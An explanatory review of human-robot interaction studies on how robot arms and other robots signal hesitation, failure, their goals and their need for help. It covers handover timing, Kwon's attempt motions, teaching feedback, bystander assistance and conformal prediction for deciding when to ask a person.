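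People may also rate a robot as less competent when it takes care. In *Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2018), 22 people handed a baton to an arm with a magnetic gripper. In one version, the arm switched on its magnet a centimetre away and snatched the baton. In the other, it moved into contact and adjusted its angle until the surfaces met before switching on the magnet. The careful grasp was more secure, but people rated the arm's competence at 4.21 out of 7, against 5.23 for the quick grasp. The speed at which the arm then drew back, 10 or 20 centimetres per second, had no significant effect on competence ratings. The two grasps also felt different in the hand, so the slower timing may not account for the whole difference.

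Both experiments suggest that a robot might do better to slow down than to stop. In the 2017 ratings, lower speed made the arm look less confident without measurably reducing its perceived competence. But slowing down is a weaker signal, since pauses affected perceived confidence more than speed did, and Terada and colleagues had also found that a delay contributed more than a slow turn. Moving slowly also makes the load look heavier, so it suits an empty-handed arm better than one carrying a cup.

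A pause might also give the person time to think. *Frictional Design in Human-Robot Interaction* (Brinck and Stedtler, 2024) describes a humanoid robot that played tic-tac-toe and sometimes held its hand still above the board for 4 or 10 seconds before placing a ball. The researchers studied videos of five people who had experienced the 10-second delays. Afterwards the players looked more at the board and less at the robot's face, and some tried new strategies. But players may make these changes anyway as they get used to a game, and the researchers left out one of the five, who seemed to freeze under stress.

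Ratings of competence don't show whether people would stop relying on the robot. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured something closer to that by having 326 people bet money. Before each video, participants staked two dollars either on the robot putting a bottle in the bin or on a coin toss, and said how confident they were in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). They then measured how the score changed after one video:

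| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Succeeded without a problem | +1.31 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Froze, then succeeded | +1.60 |

A long freeze did no detectable harm if the robot then finished the job. With about 30 people in each group, Violette and colleagues could have missed a loss of a point or more, but they found no sign of the clear penalty for pausing seen in 2017. The two studies measured different things, and people can think a robot clumsy and still bet that it will get a bottle into a bin. Zhou's viewers had also seen the same handover without a pause, which made the pause stand out, whereas each person in the betting study saw only one kind of first attempt.

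The people who placed bets had to watch each video to the end, but someone standing next to the arm can step in after ten seconds. Violette and colleagues point out that intervening takes away the robot's chance to succeed.

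## Showing what the robot was trying to do and why it cannot, 2018

Kwon and colleagues wanted a robot to compute a movement that shows both what it is trying to do and what is stopping it. A pause or a slow approach won't show a bystander that a robot is too weak for its task. When their simulated arm grips a cup that is too heavy to lift, the gripper stays in place, but the elbow rises as if the arm were lifting. The arm then lowers its elbow and repeats the movement twice.

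An *attempt motion* like this continues after the robot has failed and imitates the motion that would have succeeded. Kwon's method uses the same formula for a heavy cup and a locked door, whereas an animator would have to draw each motion separately.

### Moving the arm while the gripper stays put

The formula needs two facts about the task. The *failure point*, xf, is the position and orientation beyond which the end-effector can make no progress. The *desired pose*, xd, is the position and orientation the end-effector should have reached. For the cup, xf is where the gripper first grasps it on the table, and xd is directly above that.

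A robot can move its arm while keeping its hand still only if the arm has more joints than it needs to place the hand. It takes six numbers to describe a gripper's position and orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to control them all. The simulated robot in this work was a PR2, the same model as in Takayama's animations. Each of its arms has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow without moving its hand, as a person can with a palm flat on a table. A six-jointed arm like the one in Zhou's handover generally can't do this unless its base moves.

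Kwon and colleagues write the attempt as a sequence of postures ξ0, ξ1, …, ξT, each of which lists the robot's joint angles. They look for the sequence that minimises

c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξt+1 − ξt‖²

under two conditions. The end-effector must stay at xf throughout, and the robot must not collide with anything.

The first term, c, measures how much the attempt differs from success. The second keeps the motion smooth by adding up the squared changes from each posture to the next. Turning a joint by 0.4 radians in one step adds 0.16 to the sum, while spreading the turn over four steps adds only 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. A larger λ makes smoothness matter less. Because c compares only the first and last postures, it mainly determines where the elbow ends up, and the smoothness term determines how the elbow gets there.

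The complete performance goes like this:

1. The robot carries out the task normally until it reaches the failure point.
2. It performs the attempt.
3. It runs the attempt backwards, which the researchers call the *rewind*.
4. It repeats the attempt and the rewind twice.

Computing an attempt took about half a second when the robot's base stood still and a few seconds when the base could move too, so a robot could discover that it is stuck and work out its attempt on the spot. In the simulations, the researchers' software tried the possible postures for holding the cup and kept whichever gave the best attempt. But a robot that learns the cup's weight only by pulling on it has already settled into a posture, which may leave less room for the elbow to rise.

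### What the rest of the arm should copy

"Similar to success" can mean several things when the hand cannot move. Kwon and colleagues compared three versions of the cost:

- *Joint configuration.* The joint angles should change as they would in a successful movement.
- *Each body point's own motion.* The elbow and shoulder should each travel as they would have travelled if the robot had succeeded.
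- *Copying the end-effector.* The elbow, shoulder and base should each travel the way the gripper would have travelled.

Each version also needs a way to score how well one movement matches another. Let v be the movement the robot makes, w the movement it should imitate, and θ the angle between them. The researchers tried three measures, and a lower score is better on all of them:

- squared distance: ‖v − w‖²
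- dot product: −‖v‖ ‖w‖ cos θ
- projection: −‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)^k

An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose the gripper should have risen 0.20 metres, and the elbow is supposed to copy that motion. In option A, the elbow moves 0.10 metres straight up. In option B, it moves 0.25 metres at 60 degrees from the vertical.

| Measure | Option A | Option B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
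| Squared distance | 0.10² = 0.010 | 0.053 | A |
| Dot product | −0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = −0.020 | −0.25 × 0.20 × 0.5 = −0.025 | B |
| Projection, k = 3 | −0.10 × 0.20 × 1³ = −0.020 | −0.25 × 0.20 × 0.5³ = −0.006 | A |

The dot product counts only the upward part of each movement. Option B rises 12.5 centimetres and option A rises 10, so B scores higher, even though its elbow also moves nearly 22 centimetres sideways. Someone watching B would see an arm swinging outwards. When k = 3, projection multiplies each score by the cosine two more times, which halves B's score twice and leaves A's unchanged.

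k sets how much extra movement can make up for a poor direction. With the dot product, a 0.25-metre movement beats option A if it is within about 66 degrees of vertical. The limit falls to about 43 degrees with k = 3 and 25 degrees with k = 9. An even k would be a mistake because it would remove the minus sign from movement in the opposite direction, so a falling elbow would score as well as a rising one.

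Option A also scores best under squared distance, but this measure discourages movement in general. Standing still scores 0.040, which is better than option B. If the elbow could move only at 60 degrees from the vertical, its best movement would be 0.10 metres long and would improve the score only to 0.030. The smoothness term can easily outweigh such a small gain, which may be why one of the simulated attempts hardly moved.

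The researchers tried these combinations on lifting the heavy cup and pushing an immovable shelf, using k = 9 for projection:

| What the robot copies | Measure | Lifting | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint configuration | Projection | Elbow moves down | Robot moves back, as if pulling |
| Each point's own motion | Projection | Clear | Robot swings to its left |
| End-effector's motion | Squared distance | Clear | Hardly moves |
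| End-effector's motion | Dot product | Elbow twists inwards, exaggerated | Clear |
| End-effector's motion | Projection | Elbow rises | Robot moves towards the shelf |

Copying each point's own motion can fail to show what the robot is trying to do, even though it seems like the most faithful method. In the pushing task, the robot's elbow sticks out to the right when its arm is bent, and a successful push would straighten the arm and tuck the elbow in to the left. The robot reproduces that leftward movement as strongly as it can, and the result doesn't look like pushing. People watching a push look for movement in the direction the shelf should go, and only the third version of the cost favors that movement in every part of the robot.

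Kwon and colleagues chose the winning combination by inspecting the simulated motions themselves, then used it with k = 3 on three more tasks: opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways. Viewers saw only attempts from this combination, so the studies do not show how much worse the other combinations would have done with them.

### Why going back and forth helps

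Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2018 work, connects attempts to an observer model. Zhou's model has a watcher who infers how much the robot knows. Huang's watcher infers two things at once, what the robot wants and what limits it. The likelihood of a movement is a product over its steps:

P(movement | goal, limits) = Π P(action | goal, limits) × P(result | action, limits)

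The first factor is high if the action makes sense for that goal. The second is zero if the limits make the result impossible, so a single impossible step rules out a whole explanation.

Huang tried this with a simulated robot on a grid of squares. Two squares were goals, one worth more than the other, and a barrier of grey squares kept the robot from both. The watcher did not know which goal the robot preferred, whether it could cross grey squares, or how long its power would last, which could be anywhere from one to ten steps or indefinitely. That makes 2 × 2 × 11 = 44 possible explanations. Huang's program searched for the movement that would make the true explanation most probable to the watcher. The robot went as close as it could to the better goal, then moved back and forth there, which in one case raised the watcher's belief in the true explanation above 95%.

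Moving close to a goal shows which goal the robot is trying to reach. Moving back and forth shows that it still has power, because a robot whose battery lasts only ten steps could not move on the eleventh. If it stopped at the barrier, it would look the same as a robot with a flat battery. The motion resembles the shuttling of Kobayashi and Yamada's robot, but here a calculation produces it.

If a robot can't reach any goal, no action brings it a reward, so a perfectly rational robot has no reason to move. To make the calculation work, Huang had to assume that people who see a robot get closer to a goal take this as a sign that the robot wants to reach that goal. The formula for the arm uses that idea as a shortcut. It makes the robot's movement resemble a successful one without calculating what anyone will believe, so only experiments could show whether people would understand it.

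### How fast and how often

Kwon and colleagues began with the timing. They showed 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk three versions of one attempt, at slow, moderate and fast speeds. The rewind was always moderate. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements on a five-point scale, and Huang gives the averages:

| Statement | Slow attempt | Moderate attempt | Fast attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
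| It was easy to tell the goal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| I was confused about what the robot was trying to do | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| It was clear why the robot failed | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Fast attempts did best, and 58% of participants ranked them first. The researchers suggest that the faster part of the motion looks like the purposeful part, where the robot spends more energy. Increasing the speed beyond moderate made almost no difference to how well people understood what the robot was trying to do, and mainly helped them understand why it could not do it.

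This differs from the handover in Zhou's experiments, where a slow arm made the cup look heavier. That cup was moving, so viewers could infer something about its weight from its speed. In an attempt, the cup doesn't move at all, and the speed of the elbow suggests how hard the robot is trying.

Another 60 people compared a single attempt with three in a row. With repetition, agreement that the goal was easy to tell rose from 3.4 to 4.3, agreement that the cause was clear rose from 2.3 to 3.1, and confusion fell from 2.7 to 2.0. All three differences were significant.

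In the timing study, the researchers told participants the robot's goal and why it failed before asking which version expressed them best. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but people who already know what a movement means may find it clearer than it is. Even so, participants rated their agreement that the cause was clear at only 3.4 for the best timing, not far above the neutral 3.

### Attempts against repeated failure

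In the main study, 120 new participants had to work out the robot's goal and the cause of its failure for themselves. Each watched one of five tasks, with 24 people per task. Half saw the attempt, and the other half saw the robot repeat its failing action. Both groups saw three repetitions at matching speeds, so neither version had an advantage in timing.

Participants first described the robot's goal in their own words, then rated four possible goals from 1 to 5 and ranked them. For the cup, the wrong goals were pushing it, pulling it and knocking it over. Participants followed a similar procedure for the cause.

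With repeated failure, 60% of participants ranked the correct goal first, and with attempts 95% did. The correct goal's average rank improved from 1.65 to 1.05, and the correct cause's from 3.02 to 1.98. Ranking the five causes at random would put the correct one third on average, so viewers learned essentially nothing about the cause from repeated failure.

Huang reports how strongly participants agreed with the correct answers for each task:

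| Task | Goal, attempt | Goal, repeated failure | Cause, attempt | Cause, repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a heavy cup | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Open a locked cabinet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Turn a locked door handle | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Push an immovable shelf | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Push a shelf sideways | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

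Each figure for a single task comes from only 12 people, so small differences mean little. It is still informative that nearly all the improvement in recognising the goal comes from the two pushing tasks. People can guess what comes next when a gripper closes on a cup or a handle, but a hand resting against a shelf gives them little indication of the goal.

The method worked least well on the heavy cup, the example used to introduce it. Viewers already knew that the robot wanted to lift the cup, so they learned almost nothing new about its goal from seeing the attempt. The attempt did raise agreement that the cup was too heavy, but only to 2.5, which is still on the disagree side of the scale. Perhaps people don't expect a cup to be too heavy for a robot, whereas they know that doors lock and that shelves can be hard to move.

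Some viewers may have preferred another correct explanation, that "the robot was not strong enough". This was one of the causes they rated, and Kwon and colleagues did not count it as an error because the method isn't meant to distinguish a heavy cup from a weak arm. Attempts had no significant effect on ratings of that cause. The distinction matters little to someone deciding how to help, since emptying the cup solves either problem. It matters more for what people expect next, because the robot can probably lift the other cups on the table if this one is unusually heavy, but may not be able to if its arm is weak.

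The written answers support the ratings. People who saw attempts were more likely to describe both the goal (p = 0.0003) and the cause (p = 0.0002) correctly in their own words. This is reassuring because some wrong answers on the lists were easy to dismiss, such as that the robot was trying to stroke a box.

### The same heave for a different cause

The formula uses the failure point and the desired pose, but not the cause of the failure. The robot would raise its elbow in the same way if someone had glued an empty cup to the table or if a faulty safety limit in its software stopped the gripper from rising. Viewers work out the cause by combining the movement with what they know about cups and doors.

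An attempt therefore shows the robot's goal accurately, provided the robot has the correct goal. It shows the cause of the failure accurately only when something outside the robot's control software is holding the gripper back, as was always the case in the study. Attempts lowered the average rating of the wrong causes, including breakdown, and the researchers treated this as an improvement. If the robot really had broken down, the same effect would lead people away from the correct answer. They might then unload a cup that was never heavy and leave the fault unfixed.

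A designer could reduce this risk by letting the robot perform an attempt only after another check, such as measuring the force on its wrist. If the force is near the arm's limit, the object is probably heavy or stuck. If the gripper stops while the force is low, the robot should call for an operator instead.

### Trust in a robot that has just failed

After answering questions about one version, participants saw the other, introduced as a second robot, and rated both. Huang gives these averages on the five-point scale:

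| Statement | Attempt | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| The motion made me want to help the robot | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| The robot is trustworthy | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| The robot is a good teammate | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| I would be willing to collaborate with it | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| It reminded me of a Disney or Pixar character | 2.6 | 2.1 |

All five differences were significant (p < 0.0001). They are probably larger than they would be if each person had seen only one robot. The study asked about the goal and the cause in both ways, which makes it possible to compare:

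| | Separate groups: attempt, repeated failure | Side by side: attempt, repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4.7, 4.0 | 4.7, 1.7 |
| Cause | 3.7, 2.9 | 4.1, 1.8 |

Separate groups rated how well the true answer described the robot, while people who saw both robots rated how easy or clear the answer was. Despite this difference in the questions, the fall from 4.0 to 1.7 suggests that repeated failure looked much worse once people had an attempt to compare it with. The ratings of trust and willingness to help come entirely from the side-by-side part, which Kwon and colleagues chose to give participants a common reference point. That design shows which robot people prefer, but it shows less about how someone would feel on meeting a single stuck robot.

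The rating for helping also measures how much viewers wanted to help, not whether they would actually do it. They were watching a video, so they couldn't empty the cup, and saying they wanted to help took no real effort. The passersby who helped the robot in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* had to stop walking to do it. Wanting to help is still reasonable to measure early on, because a person who understands the problem but doesn't want to help will leave the robot stuck.

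The rise in trust is harder to defend as a benefit. Both robots failed at the same task three times, and neither showed more strength. If trust means expecting a robot to succeed, people should have trusted both equally, and the extra 0.7 points are a reaction to style. People who trust a robot more after it has failed could rely on it too much.

A more favourable reading is that "trustworthy" can also mean open about one's limits, and a robot that shows when it is stuck is safer to work with than one that doesn't. The study's results can't be used to distinguish these meanings. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would judge more accurately what the robot could do in other tasks, but they did not test this. A simple test would have been to show participants a half-full cup, an unlocked cabinet and a lighter shelf, and ask which the robot could manage.

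A separate study in Huang's thesis came closer to measuring calibration, though it did not involve expressive motion. Its 72 participants learned about programs that play Pong, the video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. Some saw examples of moments that the program rated as critical and how it acted in them. Everyone then looked at new situations and said whether they would take control, which was the right answer only where the program would make a mistake. Even among people who had seen only correct examples, almost half chose to take over in a situation much like one that the program had just handled well.

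### Failures with nothing to imitate

Kwon and colleagues say that their method does not cover failures to grasp or perceive, and the formula shows why. If a gripper reaches a cup but its fingers can't hold it, the gripper is already where it should be, so xd and xf are the same. With no movement left to copy, the projection measure gives every attempt the same score, and the smoothness term makes standing still the best solution. A robot that cannot tell which of two cups to take has no single xd to aim for.

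The arm also has nothing to copy in some twisting tasks, because the winning cost copies the gripper's change of position but not its change of orientation. The method works for a door handle because the handle's free end moves down as it turns. If a robot grips a stuck knob at its centre, success would rotate the gripper without moving it. The researchers also mention a stuck valve, for which the method would work if the robot held the wheel by its rim.

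The method also works poorly for objects just out of reach, because an arm at full stretch is nearly straight and its elbow has little room to move. Being unable to reach an object is one of the most common failures for a robot arm, and two later studies addressed it with hand-designed movements.

In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed the answers of 372 people who watched a video of a robot called Baxter. In the video, someone asked Baxter for a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the researchers did not tell the viewers this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

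In every version, viewers wanted an explanation. They found the purpose of the arm movement unclear and took the headshake as a refusal. About 26% said they wanted one because the failure went against their expectations. Another 12% wanted one so they could fix or help the robot, which suggests that people willing to help may not know how.

These results count against the idea that viewers will understand any movement towards a goal. They are weaker evidence against attempts as Kwon and colleagues define them, because Baxter's reaching was closer to repeated failure, which had also done badly in 2018. Viewers could also have misjudged the distance, because on a flat video a cup just out of reach looks much like one within reach.

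A robot lamp built at Apple used more elaborate movements for the same problem. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, filmed it trying to reach a note that was too far away. In the plain version, the lamp moved towards the note until it could go no further, then announced the error aloud. In the expressive version, it hesitated first, stretched its body to show effort, looked back at the person and shook its head before speaking.

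Twenty-one people, all recruited within the company, rated both versions. Across six tasks, expressive movement nearly doubled the average rating, from 29 to 56 out of 100. Most of the benefit came from social tasks such as dancing to music. For the out-of-reach note, the expressive lamp did not score significantly higher on intelligence, engagement or people's willingness to interact with it.

Viewers' comments point to two reasons. Even the plain lamp had to stretch towards the note, and one viewer thought it "seemed to struggle". Another disliked the way the expressive lamp swung itself to gain momentum, because it looked fake. Any attempt motion carries this risk. Raising an elbow does not help to lift a cup, and a viewer who realises that may see the movement as a performance rather than the explanation the designer intended. Hu and colleagues did not ask whether viewers understood the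 failure, and the lamp's spoken message explained it in both versions.

Other robots have used simpler gestures. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) describes a two-armed robot, with no head or voice, that jerks its arm when it can't carry out an instruction. The person who gave the instruction already knows the goal, so the jerk may be enough to show that something went wrong, but it doesn't show why.

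### Acting out the weight

*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Stockholm in which 55 people with no experience of physical work with robots helped a Baxter robot put 16 household objects on a shelf. The researchers planned failures for nine of the objects, and the participants had to respond to them. When an object was too heavy to carry, the robot lowered its arm with the object still in its gripper, shook its head and moved the object to where the person could take it.

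The Stockholm robot lets its arm sink to imitate the effect of the weight, whereas Kwon's robot raises its elbow to imitate the intended lift. The sinking arm might better convey that an object is heavy, which is where the 2018 attempt was least convincing. It would probably convey a goal less clearly, though the people in Stockholm already knew that everything had to go on the shelf. Neither study compared the two movements.

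Khanna and colleagues originally planned to study spoken explanations. They added the gestures after pilot tests in which people needed more help to understand the failure when they heard only a brief statement, such as that the robot couldn't carry the object. In the final experiment, the robot combined its gestures with speech at one of three levels of detail. People's success in resolving the failures depended on both the amount of explanation and the type of failure.

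Every participant saw the gestures, so the experiment can't show how much the gestures contributed. One group of 11 participants came closest to relying on gestures alone. The robot gave them full explanations in the first round, shortened them in the next two, and used only gestures in the fourth. By then they had heard the robot explain what each kind of failure meant, so they were drawing on their memory of those explanations as well as on the gestures.

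## Showing helpers and teachers where help is needed, 2016–2026

People who watched Kwon's attempt motions said they wanted to help the robot, but a willing helper can still do the wrong thing. Teachers have a similar problem, because the most useful lesson depends on what the robot has misunderstood. A movement that attracts attention is more useful if it also shows what kind of help the robot needs.

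### Getting the right response

*It's your turn!* (2021) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people shared a pick-and-place job with an industrial robot arm and had to realise when it was their turn to act. The arm gave no signal, made a gesture, showed a light on its gripper, or combined the gesture with the light. Pointing gestures helped people work out what to do next, but the light often misled them. They tended to think the robot was asking them to hand it the object, perhaps because a light on a gripper draws attention to where an object would go. Counting how many people reacted would have missed this mistake. The researchers found nothing in people's behaviour that explained why some took over from the robot immediately and others needed time to explore.

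Light has worked better elsewhere. In *Using nonverbal signals to request help during human-robot collaboration*, Cha and Mataric (2016) used light and sound to request help from a human partner. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) lists their study among the successful tests of wordless requests. An alert may be enough for a partner in a shared task, who already knows what the robot is trying to do, whereas a stranger in the street also has to work out the goal.

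*From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) describes an exercise in which some people played pedestrians and others played robots that needed their help, for example to press the button at a traffic light. The robot players had only a box and a pole for a body. Three pedestrian players weren't sure what the robot wanted and asked for confirmation. One robot player answered by stepping back and then moving towards the button again. The repeated movement worked as a "yes" because it came in reply to a question, so a real robot could copy it only if it could tell that someone had asked one.

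When pedestrians ignored the request, a few robot players became more insistent. One participant, who had wanted to get away, later called the interaction "needy" and "creepy". The ChairBot's forward-and-back gesture had caused similar resentment among people who already understood it.

Few studies have counted how many people physically help a robot because of its movement. In the experiments with Kobayashi and Yamada's miniature robot and with the ChairBot, people had to move a cup or step aside to help. Passersby in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* also helped, but most had read an explanation first. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes another experiment, in which the small humanoid robot NAO asked passersby in a friendly, polite or indirect manner to open a door. These manners combined speech with gestures, so comparing them cannot isolate the gestures' effect.

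### What people say they would do

Yu and colleagues asked 24 people in virtual reality whether they would help a delivery robot. In three situations taken from online videos of delivery robots, the robot needed someone to move out of its way, press a traffic light button, or push it when it was stuck. It asked for help through speech, emotional expression or a game projected on the ground.

The games were based on classic arcade games. When the robot was stuck, it projected a Pac-Man in front of itself and several ghosts in the direction it was trying to go, so a person who chased the ghosts would push the robot the right way. At the traffic light, an arrow pointed to the pole with the button. The projections both showed people what to do and made the job more fun, and either effect could explain why people were more willing to help. Willingness increased more for problems that needed more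 physical effort.

Emotional expression made people sympathise with the robot but lowered their cognitive trust, which is trust based on how capable and reliable they judge the robot to be. In Kwon's study, by contrast, the attempt motion raised ratings of both trust and willingness to help. Because a robot can gain sympathy without gaining trust, researchers need to measure the two separately. Participants found speech less polite and more uncomfortable.

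Kopka and Krause (2021), in *Can You Help Me?*, showed 233 people animated pictures of a self-driving cargo bike lying on the ground and asked how much they agreed that they would pick it up. On a five-point scale, agreement was 0.03 points lower with a flashing yellow light and 0.18 points lower with an orange one, and neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that the lights made little difference because the fallen bike already made the need for help obvious.

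Kopka and Krause say the study's biggest limitation is that it relied on intentions. Many participants commented that they could not imagine such a situation and would suspect that someone was watching or filming them. People who rated themselves as kinder also said they would be more willing to help, but the questionnaire had asked about kindness first, so some may have answered to match how they had just rated themselves.

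### A learner that shows its guess

Researchers can test a signal more strictly in teaching, because they can check what the robot has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied a robot that watches a person sort objects into bins and tries to work out the sorting rule. Without feedback, the teacher may keep demonstrating something the robot already knows or stop before it has understood. The researchers therefore had the robot guess where each object would go as soon as the teacher picked it up. The robot moved or looked towards the bin it had guessed, and did so faster when it was surer.

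The learner starts with a set of possible rules and a probability b(θ) for each rule θ. For an object s, it calculates the probability that the teacher will choose bin a by averaging over the rules:

P(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

P(a | s, θ) is the probability that a teacher who follows rule θ would choose that bin. It is never quite 1, because the model allows for mistakes. The learner indicates the bin with the highest total, and its speed is

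v = vmax × P(most likely bin | s)

where vmax is its top speed. Once the teacher has placed the object, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update b(θ).

In this example with invented numbers, the learner gives a 70% probability to the rule "use the nearest bin" and 30% to "match the shape". The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but matches the shape of bin 3.

| Bin | If the rule is "nearest" | If the rule is "same shape" | Learner's estimate |
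|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305 |

The learner heads for bin 1 at 64.5% of its top speed. The teacher puts the object in bin 3, which raises the probability of the shape rule from 30% to 89% (0.3 × 0.90 / 0.305). For the next object of this kind, the learner heads for the bin with the matching shape at 80% of its top speed.

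Suppose that bin 1 had been both the nearest bin and the one with the matching shape. The learner would have gone there at 90% of its top speed and been right. But both rules would have predicted this bin, so the learner's beliefs would not have changed, and it would still have favoured the wrong rule. Its speed shows how sure it is about one object, which a teacher could easily mistake for confidence about the whole task. To find out what the learner has misunderstood, the teacher has to choose objects for which the rules predict different bins.

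### When the teaching improved

Huang and colleagues recruited 87 people online to teach an animated learner to sort two rings of objects into three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The researchers asked participants to make sure the learner understood these rules while giving as few examples as possible.

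Some participants taught a learner that had no initial preference among the rules. Others taught one that strongly favoured the nearest bin, or one that could not take shape into account and so could never learn the rule for the outer ring. Each person taught first without feedback and then with it. Huang reports these effects of the feedback:

| Learner | What it had learned by the end | Teacher's estimate of its understanding |
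|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No significant change | More accurate for both rings |
| Favoured the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Could not use shape | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

Teaching improved only for the learner with a mistaken preference. Teachers saw it heading for the wrong bin and responded by demonstrating more objects from the outer ring. Their estimates of what it knew did not become significantly more accurate, so a questionnaire about their understanding would not have shown the benefit.

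When the learner could not use shape, the feedback helped people recognise the limitation but also led them to give more examples before they gave up. The extra examples followed a rule the learner could not represent, which may be why its performance fell. The teachers also became less willing to teach it again. Even so, someone who knows that a robot cannot sort by shape can do that sorting themselves, while someone who overestimates the robot may leave it to make mistakes.

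Everyone taught without the feedback first, which is a weakness because practice may have improved their teaching the second time. The researchers chose this order because anyone who had seen the feedback first would have remembered the learner's limitations when teaching without it. Practice alone doesn't easily explain why performance improved with one learner and fell with another. The animated learner also stated its guess in words and acknowledged its mistakes, so these results don't show what movement could achieve alone.

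The researchers also tested a constant-speed version of the learner that favoured the nearest bin. It learned about as well as the version whose speed varied with its confidence, from a similar number and choice of examples. People tended to overestimate how well the constant-speed learner understood the outer ring, possibly because they took its steady speed for steady confidence. Variable speed may have prevented this, but people found it easier to decide when to stop teaching the constant-speed learner (p = 0.006) and were happier to teach it again (p = 0.02). Huang suggests that constant speed was easier to reason about.

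### The same feedback from a real robot

The researchers then had 17 university students teach a PR2, which turned its head towards its chosen bin at a speed that reflected its confidence. It gave no spoken explanation, and nobody told the students what the head movements were for. The robot started with a preference for the nearest bin, the case where feedback had helped most online.

Nine students realised that the robot's gaze was related to what it believed about the sorting rule. With feedback, they demonstrated more objects from the outer ring, and the robot learned more (p = 0.01). The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the demonstration. The bin straight in front of the robot was especially confusing, because looking down at it resembled a nod. For these eight students, the feedback made no significant difference to how they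 taught or what the robot learned.

The people who understood the gaze might have been more attentive teachers in general and so gained more from practice. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that feedback helps only when people understand it. A demonstration with one object before the lesson might have been enough to explain the gaze.

Half of the students learned something about the PR2's beliefs from its gaze, but almost none noticed that its head moved at different speeds or learned anything about its confidence. Viewers of Zhou's arm had noticed differences in speed, but they were comparing videos and had nothing else to do. Someone who is holding an object and deciding where to put it may notice which way a robot looks but not how quickly it turns.

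### When only the impressions changed

In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, Aliasghari and colleagues asked 167 people online to assume they had taught a robot a physical task and were now watching it practise. The researchers varied the robot's gaze, arm speed and types of pauses. These behaviours systematically influenced the eight impressions they measured, including how confident, calm, proficient and eager to learn the robot seemed.

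The experiment included no teaching, so it cannot show that a hesitant or attentive robot learns better. A designer who carelessly changed how confident a robot seems could do harm. A teacher who sees a confident robot may end the lesson too soon, like the teacher who trusts a quick and correct guess about an object that fits both rules.

*The hesitation of a robot*, a 2010 paper that Aliasghari and colleagues cite, reported that a delay in the robot's motion made learning more efficient and made the robot seem more teachable. The delay could help simply by giving the teacher more time to step in, as PentoRob's waits did.

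### Where an honest estimate comes from

In Huang's experiments, the program calculated the learner's speed from the learner's own beliefs, so the speed reflected those beliefs. But the beliefs could be wrong. A learner that strongly favoured the nearest bin would move there quickly even when the object belonged elsewhere. A robot's estimate of how likely it is to fail is useful to other people only if it matches how often the robot fails.

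The same problem arises with a *learned policy*, a program that has been trained to turn what a robot senses into its next action. A policy may give an action a score of 0.95 although such actions succeed only 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed a version of this problem with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a robot's level of caution from cases whose correct answers are known. In their system, a language model suggests several possible next steps and gives each a probability. To choose correctly at least 90% of the time, it could work like this:

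1. The designers collect 99 situations in which they know the correct next step, and record the probability that the model gave to that step each time.
2. They take the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities as a cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.15.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

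Suppose an arm gives one screw a probability of 0.55, a similar screw 0.35 and a third 0.10. The first two are above the cut-off, so the arm asks which to take.

The 90% figure comes from counting places in a ranking. If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the other 99, the probability given to its correct step is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the lowest ten, so the correct step stays on the list in at least 90% of new situations. If people always pick the correct step when asked, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot will then have to ask more often.

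The guarantee is an average, so the robot could be right 98% of the time in tidy workshops and much less often in cluttered ones. It also depends on new situations resembling those used to set the cut-off, and it covers only the choice of the next step. An arm that has chosen the right screw can still drop it, so a robot that may be incapable of the task needs a separate estimate of whether the action will succeed.

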